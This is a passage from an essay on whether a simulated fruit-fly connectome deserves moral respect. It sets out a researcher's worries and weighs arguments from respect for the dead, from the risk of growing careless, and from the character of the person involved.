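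Webb thinks the connectome is unlikely to be sentient but is troubled anyway, and says this makes him an outlier. He is troubled partly because the connectome came from a living animal, and he believes the pattern of the fly's neurons captures something essential about it. He also thinks there is a small chance that future sentient software will descend from the connectome. It bothers him that people are not taking this seriously, and he asks what we will do with the connectome of a cat or a human baby if we show no respect for a fly's.

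Webb eats meat and accepts animal testing, and he thinks it would be absurd to object to the demonstrations when scientists have used many millions of living flies. He would like people to begin practising respect, gratitude and even forgiveness in small ways, much as he tries to stay grateful for the animals he eats.

It can make sense to respect something that cannot feel. Most people think we should treat a dead body with respect, for the sake of the person who died and those who loved them. The case for the fly is weaker, because it had no wishes about its connectome and nobody mourns it. It would also be odd to hold a ceremony for the file while throwing the flies away. Webb's worry about cats and babies depends instead on a prediction that carelessness with simple simulations will make people careless with complex ones. That could happen, but people might also learn to treat the cases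 differently, as they already do with real flies and cats.

Another reason for care is that someone who enjoys tormenting a virtual mouse may be acting on the same cruel impulse as someone who torments a real one. This flaw in the person's character could make the act wrong even if the virtual mouse felt nothing. It would not give the mouse moral status, because the mouse itself would not have been wronged.

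The argument from character depends on people's motives. A researcher who removes a virtual fly's legs to study balance isn't necessarily cruel, and neither is someone who makes the fly play Beat Saber because it looks funny. But someone who removes the legs hoping it hurts is acting cruelly, even if the fly can't feel pain.
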